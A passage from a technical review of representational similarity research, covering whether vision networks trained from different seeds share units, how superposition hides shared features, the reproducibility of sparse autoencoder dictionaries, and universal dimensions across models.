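They also built a mapping that undoes the softplus, applies a linear map and then reapplies the softplus. It predicted the activations much better than linear regression, and a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not substantially outperform it. Most of the apparent divergence after the nonlinearity therefore comes from a linear mixture before it. Soft matching, which pairs single units, gave the worst predictions.

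The divergence shows that the nonlinearities matter and that some units don't match. Yamins and Nayebi see it as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities, arguing that linear agreement could be perfect after a nonlinearity only if the nonlinearity were irrelevant. Matching units are a counterexample. If every unit in B is a positive multiple of a unit in A before a ReLU, the two layers will also agree perfectly after it, however much the task depends on the ReLU, because ReLU commutes with reordering and positive rescaling.

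Partial axis alignment could still produce the pattern. In Yamins and Nayebi's account, each layer carries task-relevant information on shared axes and also seed-dependent activity. The next layer's weights suppress the seed-dependent part, which makes the networks similar again. Thobani and colleagues suggest that the best mapping may allow units to mix only within certain subspaces, which would make it stricter than linear regression and looser than soft matching. These subspaces resemble the small shared ones that Li and colleagues proposed for the early layers of AlexNet.

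### Working backwards from the output

To explain why networks keep coming back together, Yamins and Nayebi prove a "zippering theorem", which assumes linear alignment only at the last layer under comparison. Suppose that two networks' preactivations agree at some layer once we have applied the linear map between them. Each network builds these preactivations from the layer before, so

b + Σⱼ vⱼ σ(gⱼ(x)) = b′ + Σᵢ v′ᵢ σ(g′ᵢ(x))

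for every image x. The functions gⱼ and g′ᵢ are the preactivations of single units in the earlier layer, and the v's are their outgoing weights. If the layers are minimal, meaning roughly that every unit leaves a kink that no other unit in its layer shares, each kink on the left must have a partner on the right. Under some further conditions, this means that the units themselves form pairs, so the earlier layer has axis alignment. The same argument then applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input.

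The further conditions are necessary because different preactivations can give the same activation. For example, g(x) = x and g′(x) = x − σ(−x − 1), where σ is the ReLU, are equal when x is at least −1 and are both negative when x is lower. At x = −2, the first is −2 and the second is −3, but the ReLU turns both into zero, so the next layer receives the same input.

Yamins and Nayebi show that, under their assumptions, such exceptions need exact coincidences among the weights and so take up no volume in the space of possible networks. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, which they used while developing the proofs, found an exception after several hours, a pair of softplus networks that compute the same function with different inner units. A network of that size has 15 parameters (weights and offsets), but the family of exceptions has only 12 free parameters, so a network with randomly chosen parameters would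 have no chance of belonging to it.

### Do vision networks meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that good performance on a hard task is enough to force single units to agree. But the zippering theorem assumes linearly aligned outputs, a stronger condition than equal accuracy. Li and colleagues' four AlexNet copies were almost equally accurate, but they could have misclassified different images and given different scores to the categories they rejected.

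Small differences at the output can also correspond to much larger ones in earlier layers. In the approximate version of the theorem, each step backwards multiplies the possible error by a constant L. If L is 2 at every layer, the error can grow 32-fold over five layers. The zippering pattern suggests that L may be large, because if a layer's weights shrink the differences between two networks tenfold, working backwards through that layer can enlarge an error tenfold.

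Wide vision networks may also have many more units than their tasks require, which would make m/d small. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio to be moderate or high in many networks. They point out that a ResNet's layers are fairly narrow for a task as broad as ImageNet, and that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. However, larger networks may also do better because they are easier to train. Yamins and Nayebi haven't measured m/d but propose estimating it by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

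Such experiments can show that m is small but not that it is large. If a layer of 100 units reaches the same loss as one of 1,000, then m is at most 100. If the narrower layer fails to reach that loss, training may have missed a 100-unit solution. Raghu and colleagues found that 25 directions preserved nearly all the accuracy of a 512-unit layer, but this doesn't show that m is at most 25, because all 512 units could contribute to those directions.

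Redundant copies of a unit can also make the usual measures understate the axis alignment that the theory predicts. Suppose network A has one wheel unit and one face unit, while B has nine copies of the wheel unit and one of the face unit. Both networks have the same two axes, so they are fully aligned under the theorem. But if wheels and faces are independent and every unit has variance 1, their CKA is 0.78 and their soft matching score is only 0.6.

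The proofs also require activity on both sides of each kink and arbitrarily close to it. This condition is plausible in early layers, where small changes to an image change the activity smoothly. It fails under full neural collapse, where the activity is reduced to ten separate points, one for each class, which are too few to locate where a response changes slope.

Finally, the exceptional networks take up no volume in the space of possible networks, but training doesn't choose from that space at random. Gradient descent could favour solutions with exact or nearly exact coincidences among their weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect this, but they leave open both this question and whether trained networks are minimal.

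Researchers can test the theory without measuring m by varying the difficulty of the task. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments with recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. In those experiments, harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike across seeds but their weights less alike. In vision, the largest advantage of the original axes over rotated ones was greater on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 for all four architectures that Kapoor and colleagues tested. This fits the prediction, but the two datasets also differ in the number and size of their images, so the comparison doesn't isolate difficulty.

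### Where a Transformer has special axes

The theory may also explain the vision Transformers in which Kapoor and colleagues found no preference for the original axes. A Transformer's residual stream has no unit-wise nonlinearity. Each block first multiplies the stream x by a weight matrix W, then later adds its output back to the stream. If we replace x with xR, where R is a rotation, and W with RᵀW, the block receives the same input as before, because xRRᵀW = xW. If we also rotate everything the blocks add to the stream by R, the stream stays rotated from one block to the next.

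According to *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), the only obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. One common form divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation leaves unchanged. *GLF-Q* (2026), a method for compressing vision Transformers, uses this fact. It first moves the normalisation's separate scaling factor for each channel into the neighbouring weights, then rotates the whole stream and reverses the rotation at the final classifier, so the scores for each category stay the same. Two Transformers can therefore compute the same function and have perfect linear alignment between their residual streams without those streams sharing any axis.

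Inside each block, however, the MLP applies a nonlinear function to its hidden units one at a time. Yamins and Nayebi show that the m/d bound applies to these units as it does to an ordinary layer. The block's attention part moves information between image patches and has several heads. Each head computes queries Q and keys K, and only their product QKᵀ determines which patches exchange information. Replacing Q with QR and K with K(R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix R, so the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. A whole head can still have a match in another network, with the same attention pattern and output, if the other network doesn't split that head's function among several heads.

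Kapoor and colleagues' result agrees with this theory because they tested a vector in the residual stream. The theory also predicts that hidden MLP units should match across seeds, which needs a separate test. The proofs don't yet cover GELU, which vision Transformers commonly use in their MLPs. Yamins and Nayebi expect the theorem about two successive layers to extend easily to GELU but say that the zippering theorem would need a new argument. ResNets have a residual stream too, but the standard design applies a ReLU after each addition, so a rotation would change what the network computes.

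Training may also favour particular axes even where the network's function doesn't depend on them. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that special axes emerge in the residual stream and attributes them to Adam, a popular training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Rotating the axes changes Adam's steps even when it doesn't change the network's output. This may help explain the slight preference for the original axes that de Varda and colleagues found in language models. It also means hard tasks may not be the only cause of matching units in vision networks. Researchers could separate the two causes by training copies with an algorithm that treats all directions alike and repeating the rotation test.

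## Does the mixing of features in units hide what networks share?

Many units in the deeper layers of a convolutional network have no close counterpart in a network trained from another seed. Superposition could explain some of these mismatches. A layer that represents more features than it has units must mix features within units, and two networks may mix the same features differently.

### Fitting in more features than units

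A layer of N units can have at most N directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with N. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features if each feature appears in only a few images, because the features then seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network that squeezes n artificial features into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

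h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x is the strength of one feature in an example. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column Wᵢ of the weight matrix is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With two features and one hidden value, the network could keep one feature and drop the other. It could also use W = [1, −1] and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, then h = 1 and the two outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, which is correct. Feature 2 works the same way. The scheme fails only when both features are present. If both have strength 1, then h = 0 and both disappear. If each feature occurs independently in one example in ten, they occur together in only one in a hundred. Without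 the ReLU, the second output when only feature 1 is present would be −1 instead of 0. A linear network never gains from representing more features than it has hidden values.

A network with two hidden values represented five features of differing importance in ways that depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five as the corners of a pentagon.

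### Same features, different mixtures

Suppose that two networks both use the pentagon, and that the five features are independent and equal in strength and importance. The loss is then the same whichever feature sits at which corner. Let network A place the features around the pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and let network B use the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. With feature 1 on the first axis, the first hidden unit of each network has these weights:

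| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Network B | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

To get the correlation of these two units, we multiply the weights in each column and add up the products. The first product is 1 and the other four are −0.25 each, so the correlation is zero. It is also zero for every other pair of units, so matching units would show nothing in common between the two networks, even though they represent exactly the same features.

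Linear measures fail in this example too. Because no unit in A correlates with any unit in B, no weighted sum of A's units can predict anything in B, and CKA and mean CCA are zero. Superposition can therefore hide shared features even when a comparison allows any linear map. Recovering the features requires a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU at the toy network's output.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out the effect on unit matching in general. Let Z be a table of feature strengths, with one row per image and one column per feature. The activities of the two networks are

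Y_a = ZA_a and Y_b = ZA_b,

where each column of A_a or A_b lists how much of each feature one unit carries. If the features are uncorrelated and all variances are 1, the table of correlations between the networks' units is A_aᵀA_b. The matching score therefore depends on how closely the mixtures agree, and it reaches 1 only if both networks use the same ones.

If only one network mixes its features, the 1/√n rule gives the drop in correlation. If both do, the correlation depends on which features each network groups together. For example, one network might combine features 1 and 2 in one unit, 3 and 4 in the next, and so on, while the other combines 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. Even the best-matched units then share only one of their two features, so with equal weights their correlation is 0.5.

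In principle, the mixing can be undone. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gives conditions for exactly recovering a sparse list of numbers, meaning one that is mostly zeros, from a shorter list of mixtures. Roughly, only a few features can be present at once, and the mixing must nearly preserve the length of every sparse combination of features. If both networks meet these conditions, an exact recovery method extracts the same features from each, and the matching score rises to 1.

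### Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually attempt this separation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The version that Longon and colleagues used, called a TopK SAE, computes

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is a layer's activity for one image, and z is a longer list whose entries are called latents. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each latent's column in W_dec, called its decoder vector, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ as close as possible to x. Only k latents can contribute to each reconstruction, so a latent is more useful if it captures something that recurs in the data. The hope is that each latent will represent one feature.

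Longon and colleagues first tried this on toy networks whose features they knew. They generated about 10 million examples with 64 features, each present 10% of the time, and the features' importance fell from 1 to about 0.11. The networks had 8, 16 or 32 hidden units, with a ReLU on each unit that made the unit axes different from other directions. They trained two networks of each size from different seeds, then trained a separate SAE with 64 latents on each network.

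The larger networks shared more features. Yet almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network, because networks trained from different seeds mixed the same features differently in their units.

Soft matching scores rose sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 units when Longon and colleagues compared SAE latents instead of units. The score approached 1 with 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features. It fell with 8 units, and they suspect this was because the two networks had few features in common. They also tested SAEs with random weights to control for the larger number of dimensions and the sparsity. In every network, the trained latents matched the true features better than the units did.

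### ResNets and vision Transformers

Longon and colleagues then trained two ResNet50 networks and two ViT-B/16 networks on ImageNet, again from different seeds. They fitted SAEs to an intermediate and a deep layer of each and compared the results on 50,000 validation images. In ResNet50, the SAEs raised the soft matching score in the deep layer but lowered it in the intermediate one. In ViT-B/16, they raised it in both layers, and by more in the deep one.

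Longon and colleagues attribute this pattern to superposition. Deeper layers represent more specific features, which occur in fewer images and are therefore easier to superpose. The features in the intermediate ResNet50 layer may already be fairly well separated, so the SAE's reconstruction errors may outweigh the benefit of separating them further.

Differently rotated axes could also explain the Transformer result. Longon and colleagues measured the output of an MLP, which goes into the residual stream. Two Transformers can carry the same features there on differently rotated axes, even without superposition. An SAE that found the features would raise the matching score with or without superposition. ResNet50 applies a ReLU directly after the layers they tested, so the increase in its deep layer is better evidence that superposition hides shared features.

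They also used linear regression, where it matters which network goes through an SAE. If two networks mix F independent, equally strong features into N units at random, a linear map from one network's units explains on average only N/F of the variance in the other's, or half for 64 features and 32 units. But if an SAE separates the first network's features, a linear map can remix them into whatever combinations the second network's units use, so the second network doesn't need an SAE.

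Longon and colleagues could generally predict one network's units better from the other network's latents than from its units, in both the toy and the ImageNet networks. But when they predicted latents from latents, the scores were lower than when they predicted units from units, except in the toy networks with 32 units. They suggest that the errors of the two SAEs add up, and that some of the extra latents may be spurious. Soft matching may suffer from the same errors, but its scores may still rise overall when latents replace units because mixed units match so badly.

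SAE latents also improved predictions of human brain activity. Longon and colleagues used functional MRI recordings from four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs three times. In the subject whose results they present in detail, the latents improved predictions of activity in the higher ventral visual cortex by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the Transformer. The other three subjects showed similar patterns. The SAEs weren't trained on brain data, so fitting them to the brain can't explain the gain.

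None of this proves that the ImageNet networks held the same features in different mixtures. Nobody has a list of the true features in these networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might construct new representations instead of separating existing ones. They also note that networks might converge on similar mixtures, and the rotation tests on convolutional networks suggest that they do to some extent.

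### Two SAEs on one network

An SAE also starts from random weights, so its dictionary may depend on its seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested this by training several SAEs on the same layer of a fixed language model. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose compared the latents' weights directly. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector. They measured the similarity of two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They then matched the latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and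 both cosines were at least 0.7.

This threshold is far above chance. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with a given vector. The proportion of latents above the threshold also hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose used a matching method that let latents share partners.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

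Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) of one SAE's latents would be missing from all eight others. The actual share was about 35%. So latents differ greatly in how often they recur, and many appear to be specific to one SAE run or very rare.

### Which latents recur?

The latents that were active most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that were active least often had none. Between these extremes the relationship was less regular, and many unmatched latents were active more often than the average latent found in every run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that frequency is a weak predictor of stability. Given one stable and one unstable latent, frequency alone ranked the stable one higher 61%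 of the time. Six statistics from a single SAE run together did so 87% of the time, and one of them, a measure of how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, did so more than 80% of the time on its own.

Paulo and Belrose also had a language model explain each latent and then use the explanation to predict which texts would activate it. Explanations of latents that recurred in more runs tended to give better predictions. But some latents without a counterpart in other runs were also easy to explain, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a latent's absence from other SAEs doesn't mean it is noise.

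The shared fraction also depends on the type of SAE and its settings, so no single percentage can describe how reproducible SAEs are. The fraction fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that use a ReLU and an L1 penalty for sparsity agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. In the experiments on neighbour crowding, about 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

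Two SAEs can also learn different latents even when they reconstruct the same layer equally well. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of an edge as a point on a circle. Three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly, because each point is a weighted sum of the two vectors on either side of it, with no negative weights. A second SAE could have the same three vectors rotated by 60 degrees and reconstruct the points just as well. The highest cosine between the two sets would be 0.5, so no latent would count as shared, although both sets span the same plane.

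In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this across several models and SAE types. Stable latents contributed most to reconstructing the activity and preserving the model's predictions, while each unstable latent had little effect by itself. But the unstable latents reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. Li and colleagues had proposed much the same about units in the early layers of AlexNet.

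### What this means for comparing networks

Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed, so none of the disagreement they measured can come from differences between models. If a researcher trains one SAE on each of two vision networks and finds that 40% of latents correspond, the rest can't be assumed to be seed-specific features of the networks, because two SAEs trained on the same network might agree no better. The researcher needs several SAEs per network to compare agreement between networks with agreement within each one. Both comparisons should use the latents' activity on the same images, as soft matching does, because the decoder vectors of different networks lie in different spaces.

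Longon and colleagues did not compare two SAEs trained on the same network. Part of their conclusion still holds, because disagreement between SAEs would lower the scores for latents and so can't explain why latents scored higher than units. But such disagreement could have contributed to the lower score in the intermediate layer of ResNet50 and to the failure of latents in one network to predict latents in the other.

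### A dictionary built for stability

SAEs trained on vision networks are also unstable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained four SAEs with different seeds on the activity of DINOv2, a vision Transformer that learned from images without labels. They defined stability as the average cosine between decoder vectors after the best one-to-one matching, and TopK SAEs scored only 0.54. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half the dictionary recurs and half is new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every vector had a partner with a cosine of 0.54.

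Their solution restricts where decoder vectors can point. They first summarise the activity as 32,000 cluster centres, C, and then build the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ.

The entries in each row of W are at least zero and add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. The decoder vectors therefore stay close to activity that the network actually produces. Λ allows small deviations, and Fel and colleagues call this version a relaxed archetypal SAE, or RA-SAE. They compared it with other SAEs and with two older methods based on matrix factorisation, using dictionaries of 2,000 items:

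| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 6.7 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 5.9 |

The RA-SAE was about as stable as the older methods and reconstructed the activity about as well as a TopK SAE. The ReLU SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE, as it was in the language models.

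One reason to be cautious about the figure of 0.927 is that the runs may have started from the same dictionary. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so the dictionary starts as a list of cluster centres. If all four runs used the same centres in the same order, they began with identical dictionaries, whatever their seeds. Paulo and Belrose found a similar problem in a study that had successfully matched SAEs across the layers of a language model, because every SAE in it had started from the same seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls the stability of archetypal SAEs "an artifact of initialization and metric design".

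The other reason is that two unrelated dictionaries match better by chance when their vectors crowd around a few directions, because such vectors have higher cosines with each other. On the standard definition, the stable rank is the total squared length of the dictionary vectors divided by their squared length along the direction they have most in common. That direction accounts for 17% of the total in the RA-SAE (1/5.9) but only 0.7% in the TopK SAE. Chance matching is unlikely to explain the whole increase to 0.927, but we need a chance baseline for each method to compare the scores fairly.

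A test with known answers gives better evidence for the archetypal dictionaries. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, and passed them through a vision network. They checked how well the best single latent indicated whether a given object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the RA-SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is less impressive than it looks. The RA-SAE's higher accuracy suggests that its constraint helps to separate objects as well as making the dictionary more repeatable.

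Two latents with closely matching decoder vectors may not have the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* recommends separately testing whether editing the contributions of matched latents changes the output in the same way. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### One dictionary for several networks

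*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of latents for several networks at once, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share the same list of latents, z. At each training step, the method picks a network at random, encodes its activity for some images, and uses the resulting code to reconstruct every network's activity for those images. A latent therefore has the same index in z for every network.

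Thasarathan and colleagues applied the method to the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with captions) and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. These networks differ in much more than their seeds. The shared dictionary had 6,144 latents and could reconstruct part of each network's activity from the activity of the others.

To find out whether a latent belonged to all three networks, they counted how often each one activated it. From the three shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, they calculated

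−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3,

which is 1 if all the networks activate the latent equally often and 0 if only one does. More than 1,000 latents had values near 1. A second group had values around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that results when two networks activate a latent equally often and the third never does. A few latents were almost exclusive to one network. Those for DINOv2 included several that responded to lines converging in the distance.

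Networks can activate a latent equally often but for different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often all three activated it at the same place in the same image. For the roughly 100 latents that contributed most to the reconstruction, 50% to 80% of activations coincided in this way. The average was lower, at 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

They also report that a latent's number of joint activations correlates with its contribution to the reconstruction, at 0.63 for all latents and 0.89 for those with over 1,000 joint activations. They conclude that the most important features are also highly universal. But a latent that is active more often tends to have more joint activations and a larger average contribution, even if it is no more consistent across the networks than other latents. The share of a latent's activations that are joint would be a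 fairer measure of universality.

Finally, they compared the shared dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on each network separately. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, they found counterparts for 23% of latents in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in the ViT, compared with none for random vectors. They suggest that joint training discovers features that separate training may miss. However, two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network also differ considerably, and without measuring that difference we can't tell how much of the gap comes from joint training.

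The training method also favours shared features, because a latent reduces the total error most when it helps reconstruct all three networks. A universal SAE is therefore good for finding candidate shared features, but it can't give an unbiased estimate of how much of each network is shared.

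## Which features do all networks learn, and which depend on the seed?

Sparse autoencoders can suggest features that two networks share, but their results also depend on their own seeds, which makes it hard to count how many networks have each feature. Other studies have used simpler tools to compare 20 or more networks. Their results help test the guess, also suggested by Li and colleagues' remark about rare filters, that every network learns the features found in many images and the seed determines which infrequent features it learns.

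### Twenty networks and 680 features

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter compared 20 ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each network had its own seed and its own random selection of 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the seed was not the only difference between them.

They defined features with principal component analysis (PCA), which, like the first step of SVCCA, finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activity varies most. In the last layer before the classifier, they kept each network's first 50 components, which preserved all of its accuracy. They then correlated the components of different networks over the test images, grouped those whose absolute correlation passed a threshold, and counted each group as one feature.

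The 1,000 components formed 680 groups, compared with 50 if all 20 networks had learned the same 50 features and 1,000 if they had shared none. At least 360 of the groups must have exactly one member, because otherwise 680 groups would require more than 1,000 components. More than half of the groups therefore represent a feature found in only one network.

This count probably exaggerates the effect of the seed. Like CCA, PCA can't single out particular directions when several are nearly tied (for PCA, in variance), so two networks that share a plane can still have different components. The grouping could also leave a component by itself because similar ones had already joined other groups.

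To decide which images contained a feature, Jiang and colleagues scaled each component by its largest value and set a threshold that 10% of all values exceeded. A few features appeared in thousands of the 10,000 test images, but most appeared in far fewer. By this measure, a feature's frequency correlated strongly with the number of networks that had it.

However, they counted a feature as present in an image if any of the networks with that feature marked it as present. Suppose each network marks each of its features in 10% of images, independently of the other networks. A feature that one network has would then count as present in 10% of images, one that ten have in 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one that all 20 have in 88%. The number of images would rise with the number of networks even though no feature was more frequent than any other. Networks that share a feature will mark many of the same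 images, which makes this effect smaller, but it disappears only if they mark exactly the same ones. Averaging the frequency over the networks that have the feature would avoid the problem.

The same pooling complicates their results for single images. Images with the fewest features showed typical views of their class and looked alike, while those with the most showed unusual examples or viewpoints. More of the networks labeled an image correctly when it had few features. But an image that activates the same five features in all 20 networks has a count of five, whereas one that activates five different features in each network has a count of 100. A high count may therefore mean that the networks represent the image differently, rather than that the image contains more.

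Random images that contain one of these features show no obvious pattern or recognisable thing in common, such as a wheel, and the most frequent features appear in most of the ten classes. Combinations of features are easier to interpret. For example, several different pictures of frogs had exactly the same set. Pairs of networks that shared many features also made many of the same mistakes, so the features seem to capture something that affects the networks' answers.

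### Directions that other networks can predict

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) used 20 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting point, all trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In each of nine layers, they recorded every channel's highest activation anywhere in the image, then used PCA to divide the layer's activity into perpendicular directions, or dimensions. They scored each dimension separately instead of sorting them into groups.

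They tried to predict each dimension from a weighted sum of all the units in all nine layers of another network. To limit overfitting, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and they scored the predictions on images left out of the fit. If r_m is the correlation between a dimension and its prediction from network m, then

universality = median(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₉).

A feature can score close to 1 even if one network represents it in a single unit and the others spread it over thirty. But most of the 36,596 dimensions scored near 0, and only a fairly small number scored near 1.

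Chen and Bonner found highly universal dimensions at every depth, whereas Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement between corresponding layers declines with depth. These findings are compatible because a layer with low average agreement can still contain some dimensions that other networks predict well. Chen and Bonner also predicted each dimension from all sampled layers of the other network, not just the corresponding one.

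In the last hidden layer of nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped images of people, sports, animals and food. The resulting arrangement of images correlated at 0.37 with an arrangement based on the meaning of their captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

A dimension can be universal without training. Chen and Bonner found highly universal dimensions in 20 untrained networks too, because random filters respond consistently to strong patterns such as broad changes in brightness. In the last hidden layer, these dimensions were almost unrelated to the captions, with a correlation of 0.05.

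The universal dimensions of trained networks also resemble activity in the human brain. Chen and Bonner used functional MRI recordings of eight people viewing the same 872 photographs, and measured how well activity in each person's visual cortex predicted each dimension. Across the networks with different seeds, the accuracy of these predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with universality. High-variance dimensions tend to be more universal, but a correlation of 0.29 remained after they controlled for each dimension's rank by variance.

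Reducing a network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions hardly changed its RSA similarity to visual cortex, and on average slightly increased it. Seed-specific activity therefore adds little to this similarity. This is partly expected, because RSA gives high-variance directions more weight.

A dimension can score near 0 even if several other networks have it. The score is the median correlation across the 19 other networks, which is the tenth-highest. If nine of them predict the dimension perfectly and the other ten can't predict it at all, its score is about 0.

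Low scores also don't identify infrequent features. If a feature has strength a in a share q of images and is absent from the rest, its variance is

a²q(1 − q).

At equal strength, a feature present in half of all images has about 25 times the variance of one present in 1% of images. The infrequent feature would have to be five times as strong to match it. But a dimension can also have low variance because it is weak in every image, so a ranking by variance mixes infrequent features with weak ones.

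Networks may share even low-variance dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that people's visual cortices share many dimensions well beyond the few with the highest variance. This may not hold for artificial networks, but it shows why low variance alone is a poor reason to call a dimension idiosyncratic.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

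Chen and Bonner kept every direction they could find, an average of about 1,830 per network. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, kept only 50 per model, which makes faint ones less likely to be included. Their 162 vision models differed in architecture, tasks and training data, so their results don't isolate the effect of the seed.

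For each model, they computed a table S of similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects, based on the last hidden layer. They then looked for a table W with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

S ≈ WWᵀ.

Each column is a dimension, and its entries give that dimension's strength in each photograph. Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of two models one to one and measured the agreement of each matched pair by its squared cosine. A dimension's universality is its average agreement across the other 161 models, corrected using shuffled images. Without the correction, frequent features would look more universal, because dimensions that are active in many images overlap more by chance.

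The corrected scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the factorisation on a single model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions reached only 64% of the agreement the method could have detected.

People then looked at the 64 images in which each dimension was strongest and judged what they had in common. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected a kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a visual property such as colour. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at all levels of universality.

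Among the 50 main dimensions of each model, those that few other models share seem to matter just as much to how the model arranges images as the common ones do. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced S. Across all 8,100 dimensions, the correlation between this loss and universality was only 0.01. Chen and Bonner found that universal dimensions tended to have high variance, but their comparison also included many dimensions with very low variance.

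### Images on which networks agree

Some images may produce similar activity in most networks while others divide them. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, measured this for 1,024 images from Wikipedia and four vision Transformers with different training objectives. They rotated the networks' activities to bring them as close as possible to a common average, N. If N_i is the activity of network i and T_i is its rotation, the disagreement of network i about image j is

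r_ij = ‖(N_iT_i)_j − N_j‖.

The average over the four networks is the image's dispersion.

To check that dispersion was not peculiar to one set of networks, Hosseini and colleagues recalculated it from three networks and compared it with the fourth network's distance from their consensus. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.43, so some images tend to divide networks in general, but this explains only about 4% to 18% of the variation in the fourth network's distance. The four networks were also not fully independent, because one was a further-trained version of another.

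The distance r_ij is not divided by the strength of the response, so an image to which all the networks respond weakly could have low dispersion even if their responses are not especially similar. But the vision networks' activity also matched that of language models given the captions up to twice as well on low-dispersion images. Weak responses alone would not obviously explain this. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified which features of the images are responsible.

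Networks that differ only in random aspects of training agree strongly about individual images, at least in their answers. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet (*Let's Agree to Agree*) and recorded which images each one classified correctly after each epoch. From early in training, most images were classified correctly by either nearly all of the networks or nearly none. If the networks made independent mistakes, then at 60% accuracy about 16 of the 27 would be right about a typical image, and almost no image would be misclassified by all of them. As training continued, the networks learned to classify more images correctly, in a similar order.

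### A shared order of learning

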